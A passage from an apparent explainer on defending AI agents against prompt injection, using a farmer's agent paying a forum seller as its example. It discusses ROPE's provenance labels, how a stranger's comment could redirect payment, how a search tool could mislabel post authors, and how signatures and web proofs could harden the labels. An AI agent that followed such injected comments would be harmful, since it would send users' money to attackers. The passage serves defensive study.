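ROPE still blocks some legitimate work. If the agent correctly adds postage to the price, ROPE may reject the total because that number doesn't appear in any permitted text. An attacker can also influence which permitted value the agent chooses. If the farmer named two sellers, a comment could persuade the agent to pay the wrong one.

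For payments, it makes sense to apply strict rules to the recipient and amount, and looser rules to everything else. A misleading comment might then spoil the agent's summary of the forum, but it could not redirect the money.

### How signatures could strengthen the labels

All these defences need accurate labels, which the agent's own software usually assigns from what a tool or browser reports. Ma and colleagues assume that the platform reports authors truthfully. But if the agent reads the forum through a search tool, the tool could drop the authors' names or attach the seller's name to the stranger's comment, and ROPE would then approve the wrong account.

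A signature that covered each post together with its author could prevent this. The agent's software would check the forum's signature before assigning a label, and the tool could not change the author without invalidating the signature. ROPE already allows for this, since it treats an ordinary web page as untrusted, even if the user named it, unless it can trace the page to an authenticated source.

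Web proofs could help with forums that do not sign their content. A proof of the domain alone would give the listing and the comment the same label, so the proof would also have to show where on the page the account number appeared, as DECO's context integrity does. The agent could then tell the seller's post from a reply.

Nikolić and colleagues want websites to mark the boundaries between trusted and untrusted content in their pages. They needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark all the untrusted content on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. If a site signed its pages with these marks included, an agent could rely on the marks even when the page came through an intermediary.

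The forum would still be the only authority on who wrote each post. If the seller signed the listing with a key that the farmer already knew, even a dishonest forum could not substitute another account. The signature would not help if someone stole the seller's key, or if the seller took the money and never sent the rain gauge.
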